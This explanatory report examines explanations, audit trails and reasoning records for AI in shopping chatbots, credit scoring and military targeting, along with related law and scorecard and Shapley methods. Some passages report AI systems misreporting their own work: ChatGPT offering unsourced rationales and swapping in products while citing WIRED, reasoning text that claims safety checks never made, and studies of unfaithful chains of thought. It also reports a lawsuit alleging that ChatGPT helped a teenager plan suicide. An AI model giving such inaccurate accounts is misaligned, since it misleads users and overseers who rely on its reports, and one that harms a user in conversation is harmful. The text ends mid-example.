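# Explanations and audit trails for AI in consumer software, credit decisions and military command

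## Explanations, audit trails and reasoning records

People use explanations and audit trails to find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system did and why. An explanation is a statement, made for a particular reader, of why a system produced a particular output. An audit trail is a time-stamped record of inputs, system versions, outputs, human approvals and actions, from which someone can reconstruct a decision. A newer kind of record, the reasoning record, is the saved text in which a language model writes out its intermediate steps towards an answer or action.

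Governments and companies have asked for such records for years, mostly under the names "transparency" and "explainability". In 2019, Jobin and colleagues found those words in 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites this count and presents case studies that show how differently lawmakers then used the words. It is easiest to see what people want from a record when something has gone wrong.

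### A car seat, a credit card and a school

Which?, a British consumer group, asked the free version of OpenAI's ChatGPT shopping questions in 20 product categories. Fewer than half of the searches that its experts analysed returned a good set of products. Morgan reported in *AI told us to buy these 8 products* that the suggestions for a child car seat under £300 included one that Which? had issued a safety alert about after poor results in a frontal crash test. The seat had passed the regulatory test, but Which? tests at higher speeds. The article is undated, and today's models may well choose better.

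A parent who bought that seat would want to know whether the suggestion was based on any crash results. In *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, the Australian consumer group CHOICE reports that when it asked chatbots where their picks came from, they named sources including manufacturers, social media, internet forums and for-profit comparison sites. The company that runs the chatbot needs to know which page led it to recommend the seat and how many other people got the same answer. A safety investigator would first check the dates to see whether the alert was already public when the chatbot answered.

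In Berlin, software at Deutsche Kreditbank turned down a credit card application from a customer with a high income and a good credit history. When the customer asked why, the bank gave only general information about its scoring procedure, according to MTR Legal's *Bank must pay fine due to GDPR violation*. The city's data protection authority fined the bank €300,000 in May 2023, as listed by Enforcement Tracker, a database of penalties under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It is not clear whether the refusal was a mistake, and the customer complained of having no way to tell.

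In a later case in Hamburg, Enforcement Tracker lists a €492,000 fine in September 2025 against a finance company whose system incorrectly declined applicants with good credit scores, with no human input. The company answered their questions with boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. A refused applicant wants to know which fact counted against them and whether it is correct. The lender has to find out whether the fault lies in one person's data or in the model, because a faulty model will keep refusing people until it is fixed. Because a single refusal proves little, a regulator needs records of all of them.

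On 28 February 2026 two American Tomahawk missiles struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the US military still listed it in its target data as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The fullest public account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), rests largely on unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its own report. By that account, an analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site then went into Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that recommends targets or courses of action to a person who makes the decision. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale information.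 Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data.

An officer about to approve that strike needed to know how old the information was and whether anyone had questioned it. Investigators need to know who classified the building, who reviewed it, and when. They also need to know who received the repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence that CNN's sources described, and when they received them (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The families are owed at least an account of why the school was on a list and who put it there.

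### How the records come apart

Any of these records can exist without the others. A bank's log may accurately record the application, the model version, the score, the cut-off and the refusal without showing why the customer's score was low. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates the events in a log from the interpretations. The events are the request that a system sends to a piece of software and the response that comes back, while a model's statement about what the response means is an interpretation. A log that mixes the two will mislead whoever reads it later.

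A system can just as easily give a reason without keeping a log. ChatGPT also recommended to Which? a soundbar on which the testers found speech hard to make out. Asked why, it answered that the model was "generally well-regarded for its compact design, ease of use and decent sound quality". It did not say whose opinion this was, and nothing linked the answer to anything the system had looked up, so it may be the true reason or just a plausible sentence about soundbars. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes asking for a rationale afterwards from recording the inputs and the choice at the time. Readers can sometimes catch a false reason. When asked for the best televisions according to WIRED's reviewers, ChatGPT linked to the magazine's buying guide but substituted products the reviewers had not picked, according to LLMBase's *ChatGPT Product Recommendations Test Shows Consistent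 Accuracy Problems* (2026), a summary of WIRED's own reporting.

A reasoning record usually contains the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. Unlike an explanation, this text is not written for a particular reader, and on its own it lacks the approvals and version numbers of an audit trail. Its faithfulness, the degree to which it states what actually produced the output, has to be measured, because in some experiments cited in *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), the answer stayed the same when researchers cut or corrupted the chain.

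Governments and developers now distinguish two principles in their guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during the task and after it. Legibility means that people can understand those decisions and actions. Fuller versions of auditability also include the agent's reasoning in the audit trail, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it, but whether reasoning belongs there is disputed.

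### A sample log entry

Suppose a parent tells a shopping agent to buy a car seat. The invented entry below adapts its fields from a design in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) and adds a row for reasoning text, which the paper deliberately leaves out.

| Field | Sample content |
|---|---|
| Request | 14:02:10. "Order a child car seat under £300 for a three-year-old." |
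| Model version | Name requested: shop-agent-latest. Name the provider reported: shop-agent-2026-09-14 |
| Data retrieved | Retailer's listing for seat A; manufacturer's page for seat A; time and fingerprint of each |
| Reasoning text | "Seat A is within budget and has strong safety results, so I will order it." |
| Tool call | place_order: seat A, quantity 1, £279 |
| Approval | Parent pressed "Confirm" at 14:05:31; the screen displayed the product name and price |
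| Outcome | Retailer accepted the order at 14:05:33 and charged £279 |

The reasoning text mentions safety results, but the agent retrieved only a shop's listing and the maker's own page. An investigator with the whole entry would quickly notice the discrepancy. A parent who read only the reasoning text would feel reassured, while someone who read only the other six rows would never learn that safety had come up. Reasoning text can therefore be worth keeping to help investigators decide what to check, even when it proves nothing.

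The record has two names for the model version because the name a customer requests may not correspond to a stable underlying model. The test runs in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) log both names for this reason. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a page's content. If the manufacturer edits the page next month, the code will no longer match, and the reader will know that the agent saw something different. The approval row needs to record what the screen showed as well as the click, so that the reader can tell what the parent approved, which in this case was a price.

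Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for excluding reasoning text because it varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. By contrast, *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agents, includes a pattern that requires the trail to record why the agent acted. But the short code sample printed with that pattern fills in only a time, a session, an action, its phase and any error, so it doesn't show what a record of the reason would contain.

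Keeping complete logs also has drawbacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain the full task, intermediate reasoning and personal data, which makes it a target for thieves. More detail does not always help the reader either, because a log of every fragment of text makes it hard to find the point at which the agent made a choice.

A log is also only as good as its protection from the people who run it. In the Flight Recorder each entry contains the hash of the one before:

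e_i.prev = H(e_{i−1})

Here e_i is the current entry and H is the function that computes the fingerprint. Altering an old entry changes its fingerprint, so the next entry no longer matches. With further layers that publish periodic fingerprints of the whole log, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history in its authors' tests, which ran mostly on synthetic tasks. It added a median of about 48 microseconds per event. The design protects only the entries that reach the recorder. Some events may never reach it, and an attacker who controls the machine can record false entries. At Minab, according to the officials, the analyst's note was unaltered but was in a system that the targeting database could not draw on.

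The same tests also bear on who can use a log. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for entries in which an automated safety rule had come into play. A query on the structured fields returned only relevant entries. A plain text search of unstructured logs had a precision of 0.013, meaning that about one in 77 of the entries it returned was relevant.

### Post-hoc explanations and interpretable models

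A log can record a model's exact score without showing how the model arrived at it. If the model is interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to follow its full calculation, the calculation explains the score. Suppose a lender's scorecard gives up to 40 points for years in the current job, 35 for repayment history and 25 for having made few recent credit applications, and the lender accepts anyone with 60 or more. The lender refuses an applicant who scores 10, 30 and 15, for a total of 55. Her short time in the job accounts for 30 of the 45 points she lacks, and five more points in any category would have been enough.

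A model with thousands of interacting parameters has no such column. Its owner can use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its score. One such method changes the applicant's details slightly and measures how the score changes; another fits a small, readable model to the large model's behaviour on cases close to the applicant's. Both give an approximation of what the model did. *Five policy uses* gathers research in which such explanations shifted under small disturbances or misled their users, and in which data scientists had no reliable way to choose between methods that disagreed. The reason a refused applicant receives might therefore depend on which method the lender uses.

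ChatGPT's remark about the soundbar is weaker than that, because no separate method examined the model. The remark was only the model's output when it was asked another question.

An interpretable calculation can still use bad data. If the lender has the wrong start date for the applicant's job, the scorecard will wrongly refuse her, even though each step is clear. She could spot the error if someone showed her the line that uses that date.

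### Stakes, readers and moments

Stakes here means how severe a wrong decision is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. These can vary independently. A chatbot can recommend a poor soundbar to a great many people, but each loses little and can get a refund. A poor car seat recommended by the same chatbot may matter only once, but the harm may be irreversible. A lender can reverse a wrongful refusal, but the applicant may already have lost the flat that the loan was for. The strike on the school was extreme on all three measures. Consumer software is therefore not always low-stakes, and the setting alone does not determine how much record-keeping a decision deserves.

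It also matters who reads the record and when. The grid shows what each reader could use and what they could then do.

| Reader | Before deployment | At the decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Notice of what the system relies on: avoid it, or supply better data | The reason in their own case: correct an error, choose differently | The reason and a route of challenge: appeal, complain, claim |
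| Operator | Test results and known limits: repair, restrict or shelve the system | The output with its sources and their dates: check, accept or reject | The audit trail: find similar cases, fix the cause |
| Investigator | Design and test documents: object or set conditions, where the law allows | Seldom present; at most a live alert | The full trail: reconstruct events, assign responsibility |

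Some of these cells are empty in practice. Nobody tells the people inside a building that software has recommended it as a target, so the first two columns are empty for them, and the third applies only to survivors and relatives. The investigator's row applies only if there is an investigator. *Five policy uses* adopts Metcalf and colleagues' three-part account of accountability, in which someone supplies information, a forum judges it, and consequences follow. Where the developer does all of this itself, the forum has a conflict of interest and no outsider can force a change.

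A record's value may rise with the stakes or depend on what its reader can still do. Intuitively, the worse and less reversible an error is, the more effort it is worth making to reconstruct it. Chang and Chang judge records by their use. They compare a log to a flight recorder, which does not fly the aircraft, and say its value lies in what the people and systems that use it can do. The analogy supports their proposed format for reasoning records, which they leave to future work to test fully.

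For many decisions the two answers agree, because high stakes tend to bring investigators with powers. They differ over a link to a crash test, for example, which costs almost nothing and reaches a parent who has not yet paid. They also differ over the Minab investigation. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, and in October 2026 The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold it until at least after the elections. Judged by the stakes, that file is about as valuable as a record can be, but it has almost no value to the families until somebody releases it. Officers inside the Pentagon may already be able to learn from it.

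## The case for light duties on low-risk consumer software

Supporters of risk-tiered regulation, which attaches heavier duties to more dangerous uses, think the law should impose almost no duties on low-risk consumer software. If records are worth more when the stakes are higher, most consumer software needs very few. When a streaming service recommends a dull film, the viewer notices within minutes, loses part of an evening and picks something else.

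### Errors that users fix themselves

Their argument works best for errors that are cheap, that the user can see and that the user can undo. A rough calculation shows how these properties combine. A record pays for itself when

p × u × L > c

Here p is the chance that a decision is wrong, and u is the chance that the record leads someone to fix an error that would otherwise stand. L is the loss if the error stands, and c is the cost of the record plus any harm it does. If nobody who could act on the record sees it, u is zero, even if L is large.

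Suppose, using invented figures, that three film suggestions in ten are bad and that a bad one wastes ten minutes, worth £1.67 at £10 an hour. An explanation prevents this for one in a hundred viewers given a bad suggestion, because the other 99 notice for themselves or ignore the explanation. The explanation is then worth about half a penny per suggestion, but the five seconds spent reading it are worth about 1.4 pence. If one loan refusal in fifty is wrong, a wrongful refusal costs the applicant £500, and a stated reason leads to a correction in one such case in five, the reason is worth £2 per refusal, far more than the time it takes to read.

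A streaming service could still print "because you watched" under a film if its customers like that, but the objection is to making it compulsory. Compulsory notices and prompts also use up attention that people need for the few important ones. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that constant requests for approval can produce habituation, fatigue and superficial consent.

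The argument for light duties depends largely on whether users can see the error, so it covers only some of a chatbot's errors. Anyone who bought the soundbar ChatGPT recommended would notice the muffled speech on the first evening, but ordinary use of the car seat would not show how it performs in a crash.

### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, reflects this reasoning in its four levels of duty. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses, requires only disclosure for systems such as chatbots, and adds almost no duties for the rest, which officials usually call minimal risk.

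The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, changed the timetable when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists credit scoring among the stand-alone high-risk systems whose deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay is meant to give the EU time to put technical standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement begins. The deadline for high-risk AI inside products that other safety laws already regulate is now in 2028. The Omnibus also added new prohibited categories (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

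| Level | Examples | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; tools designed to make intimate images of people without their consent | Ban | February 2025; new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk | Credit scoring of individuals; screening job applicants | Risk management, technical documents, logging, human oversight | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
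| Transparency only | Chatbots; deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | 2 August 2026; later for some marking duties |
| Minimal | Film recommendations; spam filters | Almost none under this Act | – |

The disclosure duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, although other provisions were delayed, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The only real concession is for synthetic media, where providers whose systems were already on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that this deferral does not cover systems that interact directly with people. The disclosure duty for those systems is still light, because a provider need not announce the AI where it would be obvious to a reasonably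 observant person.

For sixteen months, the order of the levels is partly reversed. A chatbot's provider must already disclose that the chatbot is a machine, while the Act's high-risk duties do not yet bind the provider of a credit-scoring system. Lenders do have older duties under data protection law, as the German fines showed.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble leaves lethal force to international law and defence to the member states. That may be a sensible division of powers, but it means the Act's risk levels leave out some of the systems with the highest stakes, such as military targeting systems.

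The EU AI Act's duties do not closely match the stakes in consumer software, because the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. Its high-risk list does not cover shopping advice. Under Article 50, a parent who asks a chatbot about car seats is entitled to know that a machine is answering, but not whether it consulted any crash-test results. Classifying all general chatbots as high-risk would solve this at great expense, since most of their answers concern subjects such as soundbars and recipes. Requiring a source link for safety claims about certain products would be a narrower and cheaper remedy.

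### What a chatbot must still disclose

American states have gone further than Article 50 for chatbots that people talk to at length. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* compares these laws, including California's, which has been in force since January 2026. California's law requires the operator to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI wherever a reasonable person might take it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must repeat the reminder at least every three hours and suggest a break. The operator must also publish its protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, report each year how often it referred users to crisis services, without including personal information about users.

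Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), operators must estimate users' ages, disclose that the service is AI, follow a protocol when a user mentions suicide or self-harm, and report on that protocol to the attorney general every year. They may not present the chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals. For minors, they must also provide privacy controls and take measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence. The summary lists no duty to explain why the chatbot gave a particular answer.

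An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required the disclosure to adults at the start of their first conversation each day and whenever they asked. It had to reappear at least every three hours in a long conversation, unless it stayed on screen throughout. A permanent notice had to be at least as large as any other text on the interface, and a spoken one for minors had to be louder than the conversation. The department revised the draft in October and adopted final rules on 19 November, according to National Law Review (2026).

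Whether a service is covered depends partly on the stakes. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) explains that internal workplace chatbots and business productivity tools are outside the act. Under the August draft, the department would also consider whether an output came from a bounded task, such as answering a billing question or scheduling an appointment. A lawyer's commentary, Mondaq's *What Colorado’s proposed AI rules demand of the model behind your loan* (2026), nonetheless places a mortgage company's virtual assistant "squarely inside the definition". The draft suggests a narrower reading, under which an assistant that will talk about anything would probably be covered but a menu that can only report a balance probably would not.

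Operators must keep records to comply with these laws, even though they look like disclosure laws. The Colorado draft defined "repeated" crisis indicators as signs of suicidal thoughts that recur throughout a user's interactions, so an operator must keep something from earlier conversations to recognise a recurrence. Yet the same draft required services to leave minors' memory settings off by default, so that the chatbot would not carry information from one session to the next. An exception let operators keep data for the minimum period that a safety duty requires, so an operator could hold data about a teenager even with the chatbot's memory off.

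Business groups think Colorado's draft rules ask too much. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the state published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. He asks for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) also finds that the proposed rules require more operational work than the statutes do. But EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking for stronger rules.

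The Chamber fairly complains that the costs haven't been analyzed, but that also means nobody has shown that they exceed the benefits. A daily line of text is surely cheap, whereas age estimation and crisis detection are not, and they also collect sensitive data.

### What stored conversations cost

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts, marriages and employers. A company that keeps every conversation in case someone later needs an explanation also keeps these details, and thieves, staff and litigants may get hold of them. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can expose private material to developers and auditors who don't need it. They recommend limiting what the logs are used for, who can see them and how long they are kept, and having a way to extract only the minimum evidence needed for a dispute.

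On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing the company for copyright infringement, feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get round a paywall would delete the evidence.

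The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It excluded Enterprise and Edu accounts and developers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost before the district judge in June. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from accounts the publishers had flagged. In November Wang ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed.

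The publishers gained a use for the logs of people who had no part in the copyright dispute, most of whom could not have known that their conversations would matter to it. A company can promise to keep a log for safety or customer service, but it cannot promise that a court will never demand it for another purpose. Data that the company has already deleted is safe from such an order, which is a strong reason not to require long retention of routine chats, such as those about recipes. However, the dispute does not show how often stored conversations leak, and the publishers had a plausible need for evidence that only OpenAI held.

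### A homework helper in court

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at 16. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his suicide. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility, and said in its answer that the full chat history shows ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times.

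The case is a serious problem for sorting software by how its maker sells it. A homework helper would rank near the bottom of any risk scale, but the harm alleged here was a user's death. The harm was also hard for others to see because the conversations were private. His parents found them on his phone after he died.

Defenders of light duties have a good reply on explanations. The Raines complain that ChatGPT carried on, not that it failed to give reasons for its answers, and explaining each reply would not have stopped it. On this view, a better remedy is a duty that begins when the danger appears, such as a crisis protocol or special limits for minors. Colorado's legislature chose this approach. Capitol Releases quotes Representative Javier Mabrey, one of the act's sponsors, as saying that emotional dependence on chatbots had in some cases led to suicide.

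The reply is weaker on logs. Both sides rely on the same chat history, though they disagree about what it shows. Without it, they would have little to argue from except the family's suspicion and the company's denial. The history existed because ChatGPT saves conversations by default, as a convenience. If Adam Raine had deleted his conversations, the 30-day limit on keeping them would normally have passed long before his parents sued in August.

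A compromise is to delete ordinary conversations quickly but preserve relevant ones after an event such as a crisis flag, a complaint or a lawsuit. Shi and DiFranzo propose this kind of selective preservation when a dispute begins. If the allegation about the 377 flags is correct, OpenAI's systems could have triggered preservation months before any dispute. But a family may not know there is anything to dispute until the log is gone, and a system that detects crises has to scan everyone's conversations.

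### When the app acts

When a chatbot recommends a car seat, the parent still decides whether to buy it and can look for a crash test first. The shopping agent in the sample log placed the order itself, although the parent pressed "Confirm" first. Agents can also cancel bookings, send messages and edit shared files, sometimes without asking. The user may not see an error until it has taken effect, and the error may harm someone else.

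In a study dated August 2026, Shi and DiFranzo examined how well public material on such agents would let someone follow an action from permission to remedy. They sampled 63 documents released since 2020, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One coder read each document and marked functions such as logging, human checkpoints and appeal as clearly present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable.

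Of the 63 documents, 37 clearly included records of what an agent did. Only six clearly included a check before a consequential action, four a checker independent of the agent, and two a way to undo or repair an effect. Only one clearly gave people a way to challenge an action and have it reviewed, and it was a general work on contestable design rather than a description of a running agent. The records mostly helped developers reproduce failures and score tasks. Several documents gave a detailed history of the agent's steps but no equivalent record for the person whose work, account or transaction had changed.

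The method limits what these numbers can support. The sample included only documents that had enough technical detail to analyse and described at least one mechanism through which the agent acted, which favours tools and logs. Researchers presenting a new agent also have little reason to describe a complaints desk. A separate check of the 17 other sources found the same direction, with logs clear in nine and a route of challenge in one, but 17 is a small group. No second coder tested the judgements. Companies may also have controls that they do not publish, so the study cannot establish how many agents lack them.

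Recovery was partly visible in 38 documents and a route of challenge in 28 (the "partial" column). Designers evidently think about putting things right, but they seldom write down who would do it or what the affected person would have to provide.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to change a flight booking for two people, and it cancels the second traveller's ticket by mistake. The log may contain every request the agent sent to the airline. The second traveller never used the agent, has no access to that log and may not know an agent was involved. An engineer could reconstruct the error in minutes if someone reported it, but the traveller does not know whom to ask.

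Not every agent needs a full audit trail. Shi and DiFranzo accept that reading a web page may need minimal evidence and no human check, but they want stronger checks as actions become harder to repair. Since one agent can do both trivial and consequential things, they would set duties by type of action rather than for the whole product. This approach keeps the sound part of the risk-tiered view but departs from the AI Act, whose high-risk list does not cover shopping or booking agents as such.

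For a purchase, the usual order confirmation already gives the affected person much of what they need. It lists a reference number, the item, the price and someone to contact, and it contains nothing about the agent's other tasks. A similar message could help the second traveller, or a colleague who receives an email that an agent sent in someone else's name.

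## The case that a refused borrower is owed the reasons

A refused borrower usually can't tell from the refusal whether the lender had the right facts about her. Consumer advocates argue that the lender should therefore have to give its reasons. US law has required this since the 1970s. The lender must send the applicant an adverse action notice that states the principal reasons for the decision or her right to obtain them.

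### What an applicant can do with a reason

The most direct use of a reason is to correct a mistake. Suppose a credit report contains a missed payment that belongs to someone with a similar name. If the lender tells the applicant that it refused her because of late payments, she knows to check the report and dispute the entry. Without that reason, she may apply to three more lenders who buy the same report and refuse her on the same grounds. A vague reason would help fewer people and be worth less than the £2 per refusal estimated earlier.

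Most refusals are presumably not mistakes, but a reason can still help with the next application. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history from 1976 in which Congress expected applicants to benefit from learning that they had moved or changed jobs too recently, or already owed too much. An applicant who owes too much can then pay down some of the debt, and one who has just changed jobs knows that she has to wait before reapplying.

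Reasons may also expose discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, described the notices as a tool for this because they make lenders explain themselves. If a bank writes that a woman's income was too low, and her lawyer later finds that it lent to men who earned less, the notice is useful evidence. But she can't see the men's files, so she will usually need a regulator or a court to test the bank's stated reason. Some lenders may discriminate less because they know their reasons could be tested, which would also benefit applicants who never read their notices.

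Lenders reasonably worry that applicants will game a model once they know which factors raise their scores. This is a weak objection to disclosing the usual factors, since applicants improve their payment record by paying on time. It is stronger when a score depends on where people shop, because an applicant could switch shops without becoming any more likely to repay. Disclosure would then make the model less accurate. It would also let customers object to a factor that many of them would consider unfair and that I suspect few lenders would want to defend.

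### What American law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B to implement the Act. After Congress transferred responsibility for the rule to the CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) carried it over without new substantive duties.

Under section 1002.9 of the regulation, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. It can include the reasons in the notice or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons have to be specific, so a lender can't simply write that she failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

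Under the official commentary on that section, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. This holds even when the applicant would not see what a factor, such as the age of her car, has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

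Many lenders combine a score with an employee's judgement. If the applicant passes the score and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. If her score falls in a grey band and an employee makes the decision, the reasons must come from both the score and the employee's review. A lender that refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy has to name the bankruptcy. A lender with enough information to decide can't give "incomplete application" as its reason, even if some details are missing.

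The commentary also makes a large concession to lenders, who need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The applicant can guess that, but she would have more trouble with "number of accounts", since a lender might count either too few or too many against her.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate disclosure when a lender relies on a report from a credit agency. The lender must identify the agency and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. Lenders usually express these as reason codes, standard phrases that each name one factor. The law generally limits the list to four factors, or five if the number of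 recent credit enquiries is among them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added the duty to disclose the score (Federal Register, 2011).

The two disclosures can differ because one explains the credit score and the other explains the refusal. High card balances may have lowered the agency's score, while the lender refused the applicant for a recent change of job. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender that lists only the key factors behind the score has not given its reasons for the refusal. An applicant who reads only the score factors might pay down her cards and be refused again.

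### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

Section 1002.9 dates from a time when lenders mostly used employees' judgement or simple scorecards. In May 2022 the CFPB said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The CFPB added in its announcement that a lender can't excuse itself because its technology is too complicated, opaque or new. In effect, a lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse people unless it can find the reasons for the refusals.

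Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, addressed lenders that described their reasons badly. The CFPB provides sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, and some lenders were tempted to tick the closest match. The bureau told them to write in the real reason if it wasn't on the list. If a model refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender believed that people in that profession earn less. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped would probably have to disclose more than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop.

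The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau gave the same reasons for the whole list. It wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It identified no particular fault in its reading of section 1002.9. The bureau described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, a law firm's list last updated on 2 April 2026, still showed both circulars as withdrawn.

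The withdrawal did not change the regulation. The commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors scored, and a note to the sample forms still rules out checking the closest listed reason. Neither has an exception for complex models, so the main conclusion of the 2022 circular follows from text that remains in force. The shopping example has weaker support, because a lender could argue that if "length of residence" is specific enough, so is "purchasing history".

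Enforcement has probably changed more than the law. In the 2025 notice, the bureau said it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require and would not prioritise action against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still act, and a refused applicant can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### Choosing the reasons on a scorecard

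The principal reasons for a refusal can be unclear even when the model is fully readable. For example, an invented scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 130. An applicant scores 20 for card utilisation (the share of her credit limit she is using), 45 for payment history and 30 for the age of her accounts. Her total is 95, so the lender refuses her.

To choose the reasons, the lender has to compare the borrower's points with those of other applicants. The official commentary describes two acceptable comparisons, one with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark and the other with the average for all applicants. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the borrower fell furthest below the average.

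| Factor | Applicant | Average just above pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 20 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Payment history | 45 | 50 | 5 | 58 | 13 |
| Account age | 30 | 42 | 12 | 32 | 2 |
| Total | 95 | 132 | 37 | 140 | 45 |

If the lender compares the applicant with people who only just passed, its top two reasons for refusing her are card utilisation and account age. If it compares her with everyone, the second reason becomes payment history. A lender that gives two reasons can lawfully send her either list.

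The choice affects what she does next. If the notice mentions account age, she will probably conclude she has to wait. If it mentions payment history, she may check her credit report and find a late payment that isn't hers. A lender could avoid the problem here by listing all three factors. But a real scorecard often has many more than four, and then the comparison can determine whether a factor appears at all.

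Neither list shows her how much she needs to improve. If she raised both factors on one list to the averages for applicants just above the pass mark, she would gain 32 points and reach 127, and the lender would refuse her again. If she raised both factors on the other list to the averages for all applicants, she would reach 138 and pass. The commentary doesn't require the lender to mention the pass mark, her total or the 35 points between them, although it could easily print all three numbers.

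### Shapley values

A scorecard adds points, so the effect of one factor doesn't depend on the others. In many machine-learning models it does. A common post-hoc method for these models uses Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised them in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members. In lending, the "gain" is the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and a baseline risk. The share of factor i is

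φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, S is any set of factors that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. v(S) is the predicted risk when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The last bracket is the change in predicted risk when factor i switches from its baseline value to the applicant's. The formula averages that change over every order in which the factors could switch.

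Suppose a model uses only card utilisation and length of credit history, and predicts these risks of default:

| Card utilisation | Credit history | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.10 |
| High | Baseline | 0.16 |
| Baseline | Short | 0.14 |
| High | Short | 0.30 |

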